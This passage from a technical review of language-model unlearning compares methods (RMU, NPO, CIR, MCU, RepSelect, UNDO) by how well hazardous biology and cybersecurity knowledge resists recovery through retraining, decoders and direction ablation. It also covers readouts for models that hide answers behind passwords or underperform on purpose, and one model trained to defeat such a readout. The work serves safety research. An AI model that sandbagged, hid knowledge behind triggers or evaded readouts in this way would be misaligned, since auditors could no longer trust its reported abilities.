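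The first bound depends on the layers that compute h, and the second on how the unembedding maps h to logits. A loss on the logits can therefore reach its minimum by making ε small, whatever h contains. The bounds don't show that training actually does this. They also assume that the noise is independent of the context, which can't be strictly true because a network computes h deterministically from the context. The conclusion about logit losses doesn't need that assumption, since changing only the unembedding leaves h unchanged.

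Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new copy of the unembedding, or decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget questions and their answers. They used these decoders to answer the other 20%. This resembles the held-out relearning test, except that the model's layers never change. In one example, the models were meant to forget that a television presenter had hosted a party in 2005. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, and the one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but decoders at layer 28 answered 2005 for both models.

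The RMU model scored lower on the usual biology questions (31.2%) than the SimNPO (41.6%) or NPO (42.5%) models, and Li and colleagues' linear probes had found almost nothing in its activations. But decoders that wrote out their answers recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. A language model graded these answers from 1 to 4, so a fluent answer containing some relevant biology could earn partial credit. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores from decoders trained on a model that had never learned the material.

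Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned the decoders into an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model to defeat them. PARS combines NPO and a retain loss with a third term that is low when the best available decoders do badly on the forget set. On news articles, it gave some extra protection against retraining. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set, verbatim recall was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, while recall of facts was 45.3 and 50.1. The PARS scores are 35% and 10% lower, though the paper gives the reductions as 61% and 19%. On TOFU's invented authors, PARS had forgotten more than NPO before retraining, but both scored 20.4 afterward.

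### A readout that falls silent

The main evidence on the other side comes from Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. It adapts a forensic technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Here the details are answer options, and the response is an activation. From questions the model knows, Dingeto computes a direction

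w = average of [h(right option) − mean of h(wrong options)]

where each h is the activation at the option's last token. On a new question, the option whose activation has the largest dot product with w is the one the model "recognises". If w = (2, 0) and the four options have activations (0.5, 3), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), their scores are 1, 4, 2 and 0, so the readout picks the second.

When a prompt told models to give wrong answers, this readout still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time across eight models. On questions they didn't know, it did so 28% to 40% of the time. It also worked on a model that used circuit breakers to hide its answers (90%) and on one that hid them behind a password (93%). After unlearning, it mostly failed:

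| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Questions the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | 85% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU (biology) | 85% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO (biology) | 85% | 38% | 35% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 91% | 46% | – |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 91% | 51% | – |

Dingeto classifies this as erasure, though NPO on Zephyr shows only a partial drop. The readout clearly separates these models from ones that merely decline to answer, which helps an auditor who suspects a model of underperforming on purpose.

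It is much weaker evidence about the weights. RMU pushes the activations of forget text, including the answer options, towards a random vector. A readout that depends on differences between those activations would fail even if every fact were still stored. In a run that unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. Cybersecurity texts contain very little chemistry to erase, so the drop seems more likely to come from a disturbance that spreads to other technical text than from erased facts. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the readout. Recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, yet with the right trigger the model still answered 71% correctly. Low recognition therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, at least in a model trained to defeat the readout.

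### Whether knowledge leaves a shape

In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues try to measure knowledge without looking for any particular answer. They compare a model's activations for a question about a concept, such as "Which house does Harry Potter belong to?", and for an anonymous version, such as "Which house does the student belong to?" The difference should exclude the shared grammar and keep what the name contributes. If the model encodes knowledge of the concept, they expect these differences to point in similar directions across many questions. If it doesn't, the differences should scatter, which they call activation fragmentation.

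They divide the questions into ten batches, find the average direction of the differences in each, and compute

fragmentation = 1 − mean squared cosine between the batch directions

Fragmentation is 0.19 if every pair of batches has a cosine of 0.9, and 0.96 if every pair has a cosine of 0.2. In all ten models tested, fragmentation was higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter, by 0.69 on average. But Harry Potter is one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated people, since there are 20 questions about each, so some of TOFU's fragmentation may come from the variety of its subjects. Peleg and colleagues' comparison of TOFU with *Star Wars* has the same problem. They also measured each model at the layer that separated the two sets best.

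They then unlearned three concepts from three models with gradient ascent, NPO with and without a KL retain term, RMU and direct preference optimization. Models with more fragmented activations revealed less of the unlearned concept when the prompt contained worked examples, with a moderate rank correlation of about −0.5 over some 45 runs. The direction of the correlation could change for other attacks. Fragmentation may help predict whether this kind of prompt will recover the concept, but it can't yet replace a retraining test.

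### What counts as erased

Much of the disagreement about RMU is over what "erased" means. Dingeto calls knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. Reisizadeh and colleagues also require it to be absent from the hidden states. Deeb and Roger are stricter still and require that the weights no longer depend on the right answer. An RMU model could meet the first standard and fail the other two, so papers could disagree about whether its knowledge was erased and each be correct by its own standard.

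Even the first standard is hard to apply. Łucki and colleagues restored all of an RMU model's biology score by removing one direction per layer while the model ran, which anyone who has downloaded the model can do. They changed no weights but didn't use a prompt either, so whether this counts depends on how one reads "inference time". Prompts alone may sometimes be enough. In the Microsoft Research study, RMU and NPO models that had passed the standard forgetting test leaked information when questions were rephrased. But the information was about invented authors and had been learned through fine-tuning, and the scoring was generous in what it counted as a leak.

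The two sides also report conflicting evidence on NPO. Shone and Dunlap found that the answer forms in the middle layers and the last layers suppress it, so a readout of the middle layers should detect it. But Dingeto found almost nothing in Qwen, even at the best layer chosen by cross-validation. This may be because the NPO models differ. Dingeto's came from other developers and had lost knowledge beyond their target subject, and the questions were on biology rather than cybersecurity. The answer could also be present in a form that a single direction misses, as it was for the linear probes on RMU. Running the readout and the neuron tests on the same NPO models would help settle the question.

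## Sparing shared directions: CIR and minor component unlearning

Most of the losses described so far let training use whichever directions in activation space lower the loss fastest. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) and minor component unlearning (MCU) restrict that choice. Both describe the forget set's activations by their principal components, which give a flat approximation to the manifold. These methods come closest in the field to targeting a manifold, but they spare the directions that best describe the region the activations occupy and change the finer differences within it.

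The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most around their mean. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, the activations (−3, 1, 10), (−1, −1, 10), (1, −1, 10) and (3, 1, 10) have a mean of (0, 0, 10). Their first component is (1, 0, 0), with a variance of 5, and their second is (0, 1, 0), with a variance of 1. CIR and MCU also treat the direction of the mean as a component, numbered zero, because every activation shares it.

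### Why forgetting Paris disturbs Madrid

When training lowers a loss on one token, it changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = −η · g aᵀ

where a is the activation entering the matrix, g is the gradient of the loss at its output, and η is the learning rate. For another text with activation b, this update changes the matrix's output by −η(a·b)g. Overlapping activations therefore spread changes to other texts in every weight matrix, just as they do at the unembedding. If "The capital of France is" has the activation (10, 1, 0) and "The capital of Spain is" has (10, 0, 1), the dot product of the first with itself is 101 and with the second 100. Unlearning "Paris" then moves the output for Spain 99% as far as the output for France.

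Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. The update for unlearning "Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for unlearning "Madrid", but only 0.54 with the update for the same fact in German and 0.16 in Russian. So the update seems to disrupt how the model answers English questions about capitals more than its knowledge of France. Retraining on other capitals would repair that ability and restore "Paris" too. This would explain why retraining recovers so many facts absent from the retraining data in the held-out relearning test.

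*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also gives direct evidence that shared structure causes damage. It compared six models that differed in how far they kept the forget and retain domains apart. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much performance on retain text under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, the advantage was only 1.3-fold. These results don't cover recovery after retraining.

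The idea that unlearning should be more selective came from hundreds of small experiments by Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. Almost every method they tried raised the loss on the forget set, but retraining typically brought it straight back down. The most helpful technique was to change a weight only where the unlearning step and the retain step would move it in the same direction. Combined with a simulated retrainer like TAR's, this rule gave a 40% improvement over TAR. However, the largest model they tested had 1 billion parameters, and they removed TAR's first stage for the comparison.

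Sondej and Yang then found that filtering single weights misses much of the damage, which runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. This is expected because the update has the form g aᵀ, so each column corresponds to one coordinate of a and each row to one coordinate of g. In the Paris example, masking rows and columns instead of single weights reduced the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%. But a single coordinate can be involved in many concepts, so they switched from coordinates to principal components.

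### The MLP Breaking loss

Sondej and Yang also changed the forget loss. MLP Breaking is a variant of the circuit-breaker loss that acts on the output m of an MLP before the model adds it to the residual stream:

L_forget = mean over forget tokens of ReLU(m(t)·m₀(t)) / (average ‖m₀‖²)

Here m₀ is the original model's output for the same token. Later layers have longer outputs, so dividing by the average squared length keeps them from dominating.

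Circuit breakers use the cosine between the original and current outputs, which training can lower without removing any of the original. Suppose an MLP's original output is (2, 0) and training adds (0, 20). The cosine falls from 1 to 0.1, although the original output is still fully present. The dot product stays at 4, and training can lower it only by reducing the part of the output that lies along the original. In Sondej and Yang's comparison, minimizing the dot product did much less harm than minimizing the cosine for the same amount of unlearning.

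### CIR step by step

CIR works with any forget loss, because it changes only how the loss turns into a weight update:

1. Run the forget sentences through the model. For each token and each trained MLP matrix, record the incoming activation a and the gradient g at the output.
2. Find the mean and the leading principal components of the activations, and do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass, subtract from each activation its parts along the mean and 24 leading components, and from each gradient its parts along the mean and 36 leading components.
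4. Build the weight update from the vectors that remain, a′ and g′, as ΔW = −η Σ g′a′ᵀ.
5. Optionally take a step on retain text. Recompute the components after every pass, and stop once the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

In the two-capitals example, removing the shared direction (1, 0, 0) turns the activation for France into a′ = (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the full activation is 1 for France and 0 for Spain, so the update no longer affects "Madrid". The model still computes with the full activations. Sondej and Yang also rescale every update to a fixed size, so the shorter vectors don't slow the unlearning.

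CIR assumes that whatever the forget texts have in common is irrelevant to the facts being unlearned. For hazardous biology, the common part includes what a virus is, which a developer would want to keep. The drawback is that CIR targets the particular facts in its corpus. Its forget set consisted of three short sentences for each of 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, and the test used those same questions. RMU, by contrast, has to lower scores on questions its forget set never covered. Nobody has shown that CIR can do this for hazardous knowledge, and its design gives little reason to expect that it can.

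On the facts it did cover, CIR lowered accuracy after retraining far more than gradient difference and circuit breakers did. Under the 0.1% limit on damage, neither of those methods lowered it by more than one point. Sondej and Yang therefore allowed them 3% damage, and CIR still lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the other methods had almost no effect, so a comparison across layers is more informative. In that comparison, every method was limited to 0.5% damage and acted on layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 57.2% with the circuit-breaker loss alone, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with both CIR and MLP Breaking added.

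The 0.1% limit comes from 50 runs with variants of CIR. In each run, retraining restored accuracy at most to its level when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, so only the forgetting after that point was reversible. Sondej and Yang chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which this pattern held in these runs, so it may be different for other models.

### How fast each direction comes back

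Xiao and colleagues set out to measure which directions unlearning changes and which ones retraining restores. Let h₀, h_u and h_r be an activation in the original, unlearned and retrained model, and v_k the k-th principal component. They define

change ratio = |(h_u − h₀)·v_k| / Σⱼ |(h_u − h₀)·vⱼ|

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h₀)·v_k

If the activation's coordinate along v_k was 5 originally, 1 after unlearning and 4.6 after retraining, the recovery ratio is (1 − 4.6)/(1 − 5), or 0.9. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning with gradient ascent mostly changed the leading components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The remaining directions, which Xiao and colleagues call minor components, changed little and recovered less. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

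Two theorems offer an explanation. According to the first, the average squared change along a component after unlearning is proportional to σ_k², the variance of the original activations along it, apart from a small error. According to the second, after T steps of retraining,

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where c is a constant that includes the learning rate. For a leading component with cσ² = 0.5, 10 steps bring back 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99% of the change. A component with a thousandth of that variance has cσ² = 0.0005, so 10 steps bring back 0.5%. After 10,000 steps, however, 99% of that change has returned too. The formula therefore predicts a delay, which protects against someone who stops early.

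The measured ratios are better evidence than the theorems, which rest on strong simplifications. One is that a training step on any text shifts the activations of every other text by the same amount, which would make it impossible to unlearn one text and spare another. The proof also treats RMU's random target as a small disturbance, whereas RMU usually works by making the target long.

Xiao and colleagues have a further argument that minor components stay changed even without a limit on steps. They split an activation's coordinate along v_k into a part that related texts share and a part peculiar to one text. If ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance and B the number of examples in a batch, the ratio of signal to noise in a retraining step is about

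√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

With 16 examples, the ratio is 12 when ρ = 0.9 but only 0.4 when ρ = 0.01, at which point noise mostly hides the useful signal. They conclude that no amount of training on related text can reliably restore the original values of minor components, for which they assume ρ is close to zero.

That follows only if ρ is exactly zero. Over 100 batches of fresh text, the signal grows 100-fold and random noise only 10-fold, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.4 to 4. Repeating the same few examples doesn't average out the noise this way, so the argument supports a limit set by the amount of distinct related text. Xiao and colleagues infer that ρ is small from what minor components are supposed to encode, without measuring it. The averaging also offers no protection if the retrainer has the forgotten text itself.

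### Minor component unlearning

MCU removes the leading components from the activations before computing the forget loss. With v₀ the direction of the mean, the projection is

P(h) = h − Σ (h·v_k)v_k, summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

and the two modified forget losses, for each token, are

L_RMU+MCU = ‖P(h) − c·u‖²

L_MLP Breaking+MCU = ReLU(P(m)·P(m₀)) / ‖P(m₀)‖²

Suppose an MLP's original output is (10, 2, 0) and the leading direction is (1, 0, 0). The plain MLP Breaking loss reaches zero if training changes the output to (−0.4, 2, 0), because the dot product with the original output is then −4 + 4 = 0. This change is entirely in the direction that retraining restores fastest. With MCU, the first coordinate has no effect on the loss, so training has to bring the second from 2 to 0.

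CIR filters the weight update and MCU changes the loss, so a developer can use both. Xiao and colleagues ran the held-out relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 100 passes over four fifths of the facts. The table gives accuracy on the other fifth before and after retraining. The MMLU scores are for the cybersecurity models, before retraining:

| Method | Cybersecurity (originally 57.6%) | Biology (originally 64.0%) | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
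|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% |
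| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% |

Retraining reversed nearly all of the cybersecurity unlearning achieved by RMU and by MLP Breaking. When MLP Breaking was combined with CIR and MCU, retraining recovered less than six points of accuracy, and the unlearning had barely reduced the model's general ability. This is also a test of CIR by a different group. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowers cybersecurity accuracy after retraining by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowers it by another 5.6. MCU does little on its own, which counts somewhat against the theory behind it.

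The full results also include sharpness-aware minimization on top of MLP Breaking and CIR. With this combination, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 28.5%, lower than with MCU, though MCU did better in biology and on the dates of historical events. These gaps are all imprecise, because a fifth of the question sets is about 41 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, so three points correspond to roughly one question.

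"Accuracy" here is the average probability that the model gives to the right option, whereas the usual scoring counts how often the right option is the most likely one. A model that always gave the right option 32% and the other three about 23% each would score 32% on this measure and 100% under the usual scoring. A model that scores near 25% could therefore still have a weak but consistent preference for the right answer.

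To check that the choice of directions matters, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, or of middle-ranking components, instead of the leading ones. All of these runs used MLP Breaking and CIR:

| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| Random | 19.9% → 37.6% | 21.6% → 29.7% |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6% → 36.9% | 22.5% → 29.3% |
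| Leading (MCU) | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

Only removing the leading directions made a clear difference. Among models that had forgotten equally well, retraining raised cybersecurity accuracy from about 24% to 38.9% without MCU and to 32.6% with it. MCU removes only 32 of 4,096 directions in cybersecurity and 8 in biology. In biology, leaving the mean out of the removed set raised accuracy after retraining to 35.4%, which was worse than not using MCU.

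Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining in two other models, from 30.3% to 24.3% in Gemma2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% in Qwen3-8B.

A further test trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP outputs on the retraining facts. It completely restored a model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 25.2% to 58.6% in cybersecurity. The model unlearned with MLP Breaking and CIR rose from 19.1% to 35.8%, and the one with MCU added rose from 25.8% to 28.7%. This is only a stress test, because someone who has the original model has no need to recover anything from the unlearned one. In cybersecurity, it recovered slightly less from both CIR models than ordinary retraining did, although Xiao and colleagues call it strictly stronger.

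### RepSelect and the meaning of "shared"

CIR's developers have since replaced it with the method in *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), which finds the leading directions from the accumulated weight gradient and shrinks the update's components along them instead of deleting them. It multiplies the component along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the direction's singular value, a measure of its strength in the gradient, and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 leading singular values. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 therefore keeps 1% of its component. The method needs only one pass over the forget set and a single update.

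They also compared where unlearning and retraining change the weights. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the part of each update that fell within the leading components they analysed and measured how much of it was in the top 50. The share was 34% for a simulated retrainer, 33–41% for four ordinary unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. This supports the view that ordinary unlearning changes the directions that retraining restores.

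Sondej and colleagues tested more ways of recovering the knowledge than Xiao and colleagues did. The table gives the probability per token of the right answer to hazardous-biology questions, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Treatment | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
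| Retraining on harmless biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Retraining on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

NPO does badly here partly because each method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. Retraining confined to the directions that RepSelect uses raised its probability only to 2.7%. Prompts with five worked examples recovered almost nothing.

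RepSelect was much weaker against tendencies. After it unlearned answers that encourage cruelty to animals, retraining raised their probability per token from 12.8% to 17.8%, only about 13% below the level without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token makes a given 50-token answer a thousand times less likely, but the model can still produce a harmful answer in many other forms. Sondej and Yang had expected this difficulty, because the activations behind a tendency are common across texts, and CIR treats common activations as irrelevant.

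Why these methods work is less settled than the results. Sondej and colleagues describe the leading components as shared with harmless text and the minor ones as specific to the forget set. In the layer they analysed, the ten leading components hold 19.3% of the variance on hazardous-biology text and 4.5% on ordinary biology text, while components 300 to 400 hold 5.0% and 3.6%. Changing a leading component should therefore disturb ordinary biology far more than changing a minor one. But the leading components' share of variance is 4.3 times as large on hazardous text as on ordinary text, compared with 1.4 times for the minor ones. The leading components are thus more characteristic of the forget set, and "shared" can only mean that they are also heavily used on ordinary text.

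A later comparison in the same paper fits that reading. Taking the directions from the retain set's gradient instead and shrinking them more strongly worked better overall, and Sondej and colleagues now recommend this version. It also has a clearer justification, because dividing each direction by its variance on retain text gives the most forgetting for a given amount of change on that text.

Sparing the directions that are used by retain text also limits what can be unlearned. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) confines updates to directions that retain text barely uses. It states that if the forget set's activations have no component in those directions, no permitted update can change them. For example, a virology fact could not be unlearned this way if the model encodes it entirely in directions used by retain text about ordinary biology.

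### Beyond a few hundred facts

CIR and MCU have been tested on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and RepSelect on one with 15.7 billion, of which only 2.4 billion are active for any token. For MCU, Xiao and colleagues tested recovery only through fine-tuning, and they list jailbreaks and rounding of the weights as open questions. The retraining data were also small. Retraining in the RepSelect tests made ten passes over 282 short biology texts, while O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 300 million tokens. Both the recovery formula and the averaging argument suggest that more steps and more distinct text would bring back more, so the most important missing test of these methods is retraining on that much data.

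Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would also take a larger forget set, covering orders of magnitude more facts than they unlearned. Existing corpora consist mostly of harmless text, so experts would have to write the sentences for it, and publishing them would be a security risk.

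## Distilling an unlearned model's logits into a damaged copy

CIR and MCU start from the original weights and try to change the parts that retraining restores most slowly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead copied an unlearned model's behaviour into weights that had never held the knowledge. The unlearned model, called the teacher, behaves as if it lacked the knowledge, though its weights may still store it. A second model, the student, trains only on the teacher's output probabilities, so it should learn the abilities that show in those outputs but not the ones that unlearning suppressed.

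### The distillation loss

At each position in the training text, the student's loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the unlearned teacher gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "London" probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. A student with random weights might start at one third for each. Its loss is

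0.05 · log(0.15) + 0.55 · log(1.65) + 0.40 · log(1.20) = 0.25

As with ELM's target, the derivative for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here 0.28, −0.22 and −0.07. Training therefore lowers the logit of "Paris" and raises the other two until the predictions match. The next token in the text doesn't affect the loss, so the student can process "The capital of France is Paris" without being trained to predict "Paris".

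The original model could also serve as the student. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13, its loss would start at 0.96 and could also fall to zero with training. Both students would then make the same predictions, but the original model would have started from weights that stored the answer.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether that difference matters. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and the four operations of arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget set. For each, they also trained a filtered model without the forget set.

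Lee and colleagues then used each filtered model as the teacher for two students, one that started with random weights and one that started as the model trained on everything. The loss fell close to zero for both students. They retrained the filtered model and both students on the forget set for up to 500 steps, and at each point took the best result from ten learning rates. The student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the filtered model, while the other relearned much faster.

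This result is a serious problem for unlearning through the logits alone. The student matched an ideal target almost perfectly, the predictions of a model that never had the knowledge, yet the knowledge was still easy to recover. Methods such as ELM can only approximate that target. The comparison controls for new learning, since the filtered model had the same chance to learn Korean during retraining.

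### Teachers made by unlearning

A developer has no filtered model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, RMU and a maximum-entropy loss. The maximum-entropy loss pushes predictions on forget text towards equal probabilities for all tokens. It worked well for unlearning Korean. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a uniform guess over its vocabulary would give, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

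They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original training text. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as the filtered model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, while the maximum-entropy teacher solved 1.3% and 80%.

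The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But the students took as many training steps as the original models had. A developer with that much compute could instead train a classifier on the small labelled sample, use it to filter the rest, and train a new model on what remains. Lee and colleagues compared distillation only with perfect filtering, so their results don't show whether distillation or filtering with such a classifier is better.

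### Damage and repair

Their cheaper method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N

N is a set of random weights like those at the start of ordinary training. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each old weight that is removed, and β sets the size of the noise. If an old weight is 0.50 and its random value is 0.20, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. At this setting, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α, and that shrinking alone could be enough.

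If β is 0, anyone could reverse the damage exactly by dividing every weight by 1 − α, so any removal must happen during the repair, when the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities again. Plausibly, the damage disables all the model's abilities, and the distillation loss rewards rebuilding only those that show in the teacher's outputs.

Repair continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has made one pass through the training text. More damage takes longer to repair. To compare settings, Lee and colleagues measured how far each one closed the gap between the unlearned model and the filtered model after retraining:

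robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget material after retraining. If the unlearned model relearned to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, robustness would be 0.5.

For language, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful benefit. Reaching a robustness of about 0.5 took around 30% of the compute needed to train a filtered model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of that compute.

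Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO, at α = 0.6, with sharpness-aware minimization, representation noising and UNDIAL, a method that distils without damaging the weights. UNDO gave the best combination of retained ability and resistance to retraining after both 40 and 500 steps.

### Hazardous knowledge and the cost of repair

The WMDP experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, and were less successful. Lee and colleagues did not have its original training data, so they repaired it with 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. That is 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens in its original training. With so little text, the model could recover only from mild damage:

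| Damage (α, with β = 0) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore used α = 0.25. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of retraining, whether the first step was RMU or maximum entropy. But it lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance to retraining. There was also no filtered version of Gemma-2-2B for comparison, so the claim that UNDO can match filtering is based on the models with 100 million and 300 million parameters.

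Lee and colleagues blame the shortage of repair data. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original training text for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma-2-2B, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, or 1,300 to 2,300 times what they used. Each WMDP run took about 7 hours on one H200, a high-end GPU, so the full repair would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. A large company could easily afford that. But if the compute needed grows in proportion to both model size and training text, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need very roughly 2 to 4 million GPU-hours. The developer would have to repeat the repair if the first teacher turned out to be badly unlearned.

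Distillation requires much less extra compute when a company already plans to distil its model. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and they could apply unlearning to the large model first. This would protect only the smaller model, and the students in Lee and colleagues' experiments were the same size as their teachers.

### What can still pass through the logits

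A student trained on a teacher's logits can learn facts that the training text doesn't contain. Suppose a sentence names one laboratory where a scientist worked, and the teacher has learned of a second. After "worked at", the teacher may give both names a high probability, so the student learns about both.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) measured this kind of leak with facts that nobody could infer. A small teacher network memorised the labels of points on a plane that had each been randomly given one of three labels. Students then trained on 60% of the points and predicted the labels of the rest. Students trained on the labels scored about 30%, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities scored about 50%.

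In another experiment, a one-layer transformer (the teacher) memorised about 3,800 sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, without learning the general rule. A student trained on enough of the teacher's probabilities correctly answered every memorised sum held out of its own training. It did no better than the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen, so it hadn't worked out the rule either.

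How much leaked depended on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. With logits of 3.0, 1.6 and 1.3, a temperature of 10 gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31, so the student has to match the relative sizes of all three logits. A temperature of 0.1 puts almost all the probability on the top answer. Behrens and Zdeborová found strong leaks at 10, while at 0.1 the student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had. Raising the temperature to speed up distillation could therefore also increase the leak.

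The teachers in these experiments had not gone through unlearning, so the results don't give a leakage rate for UNDO. They do show that the teacher's suppression has to hold on inputs outside the training data, because a student with enough probabilities to learn from can reproduce the teacher's responses to those inputs. If the teacher reveals an answer when someone rephrases the question, as many unlearned models do, the student may learn to reveal it too. An attempt in the UNDO paper to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees failed. After distillation into another small model, the student was still vulnerable to retraining.

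Too much suppression causes a different problem. *DUET* (2026) tried a model unlearned with gradient ascent as the teacher, and the student forgot little of the target material but lost much of its general knowledge. Copying the teacher only on the forget set improved forgetting, but the result was still worse than with a teacher prompted to withhold the knowledge.

Research on subliminal learning suggests another possible leak. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from a teacher through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained students on the numbers. They counted a transfer when the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did:

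| Relation between teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. The results in the last two rows contradict this, though the effect was usually small. Preferences also passed between different models when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. In unlearning, transfer is most worrying with UNDO, because its student is a damaged copy of its teacher. A student that starts from random weights should be safer.

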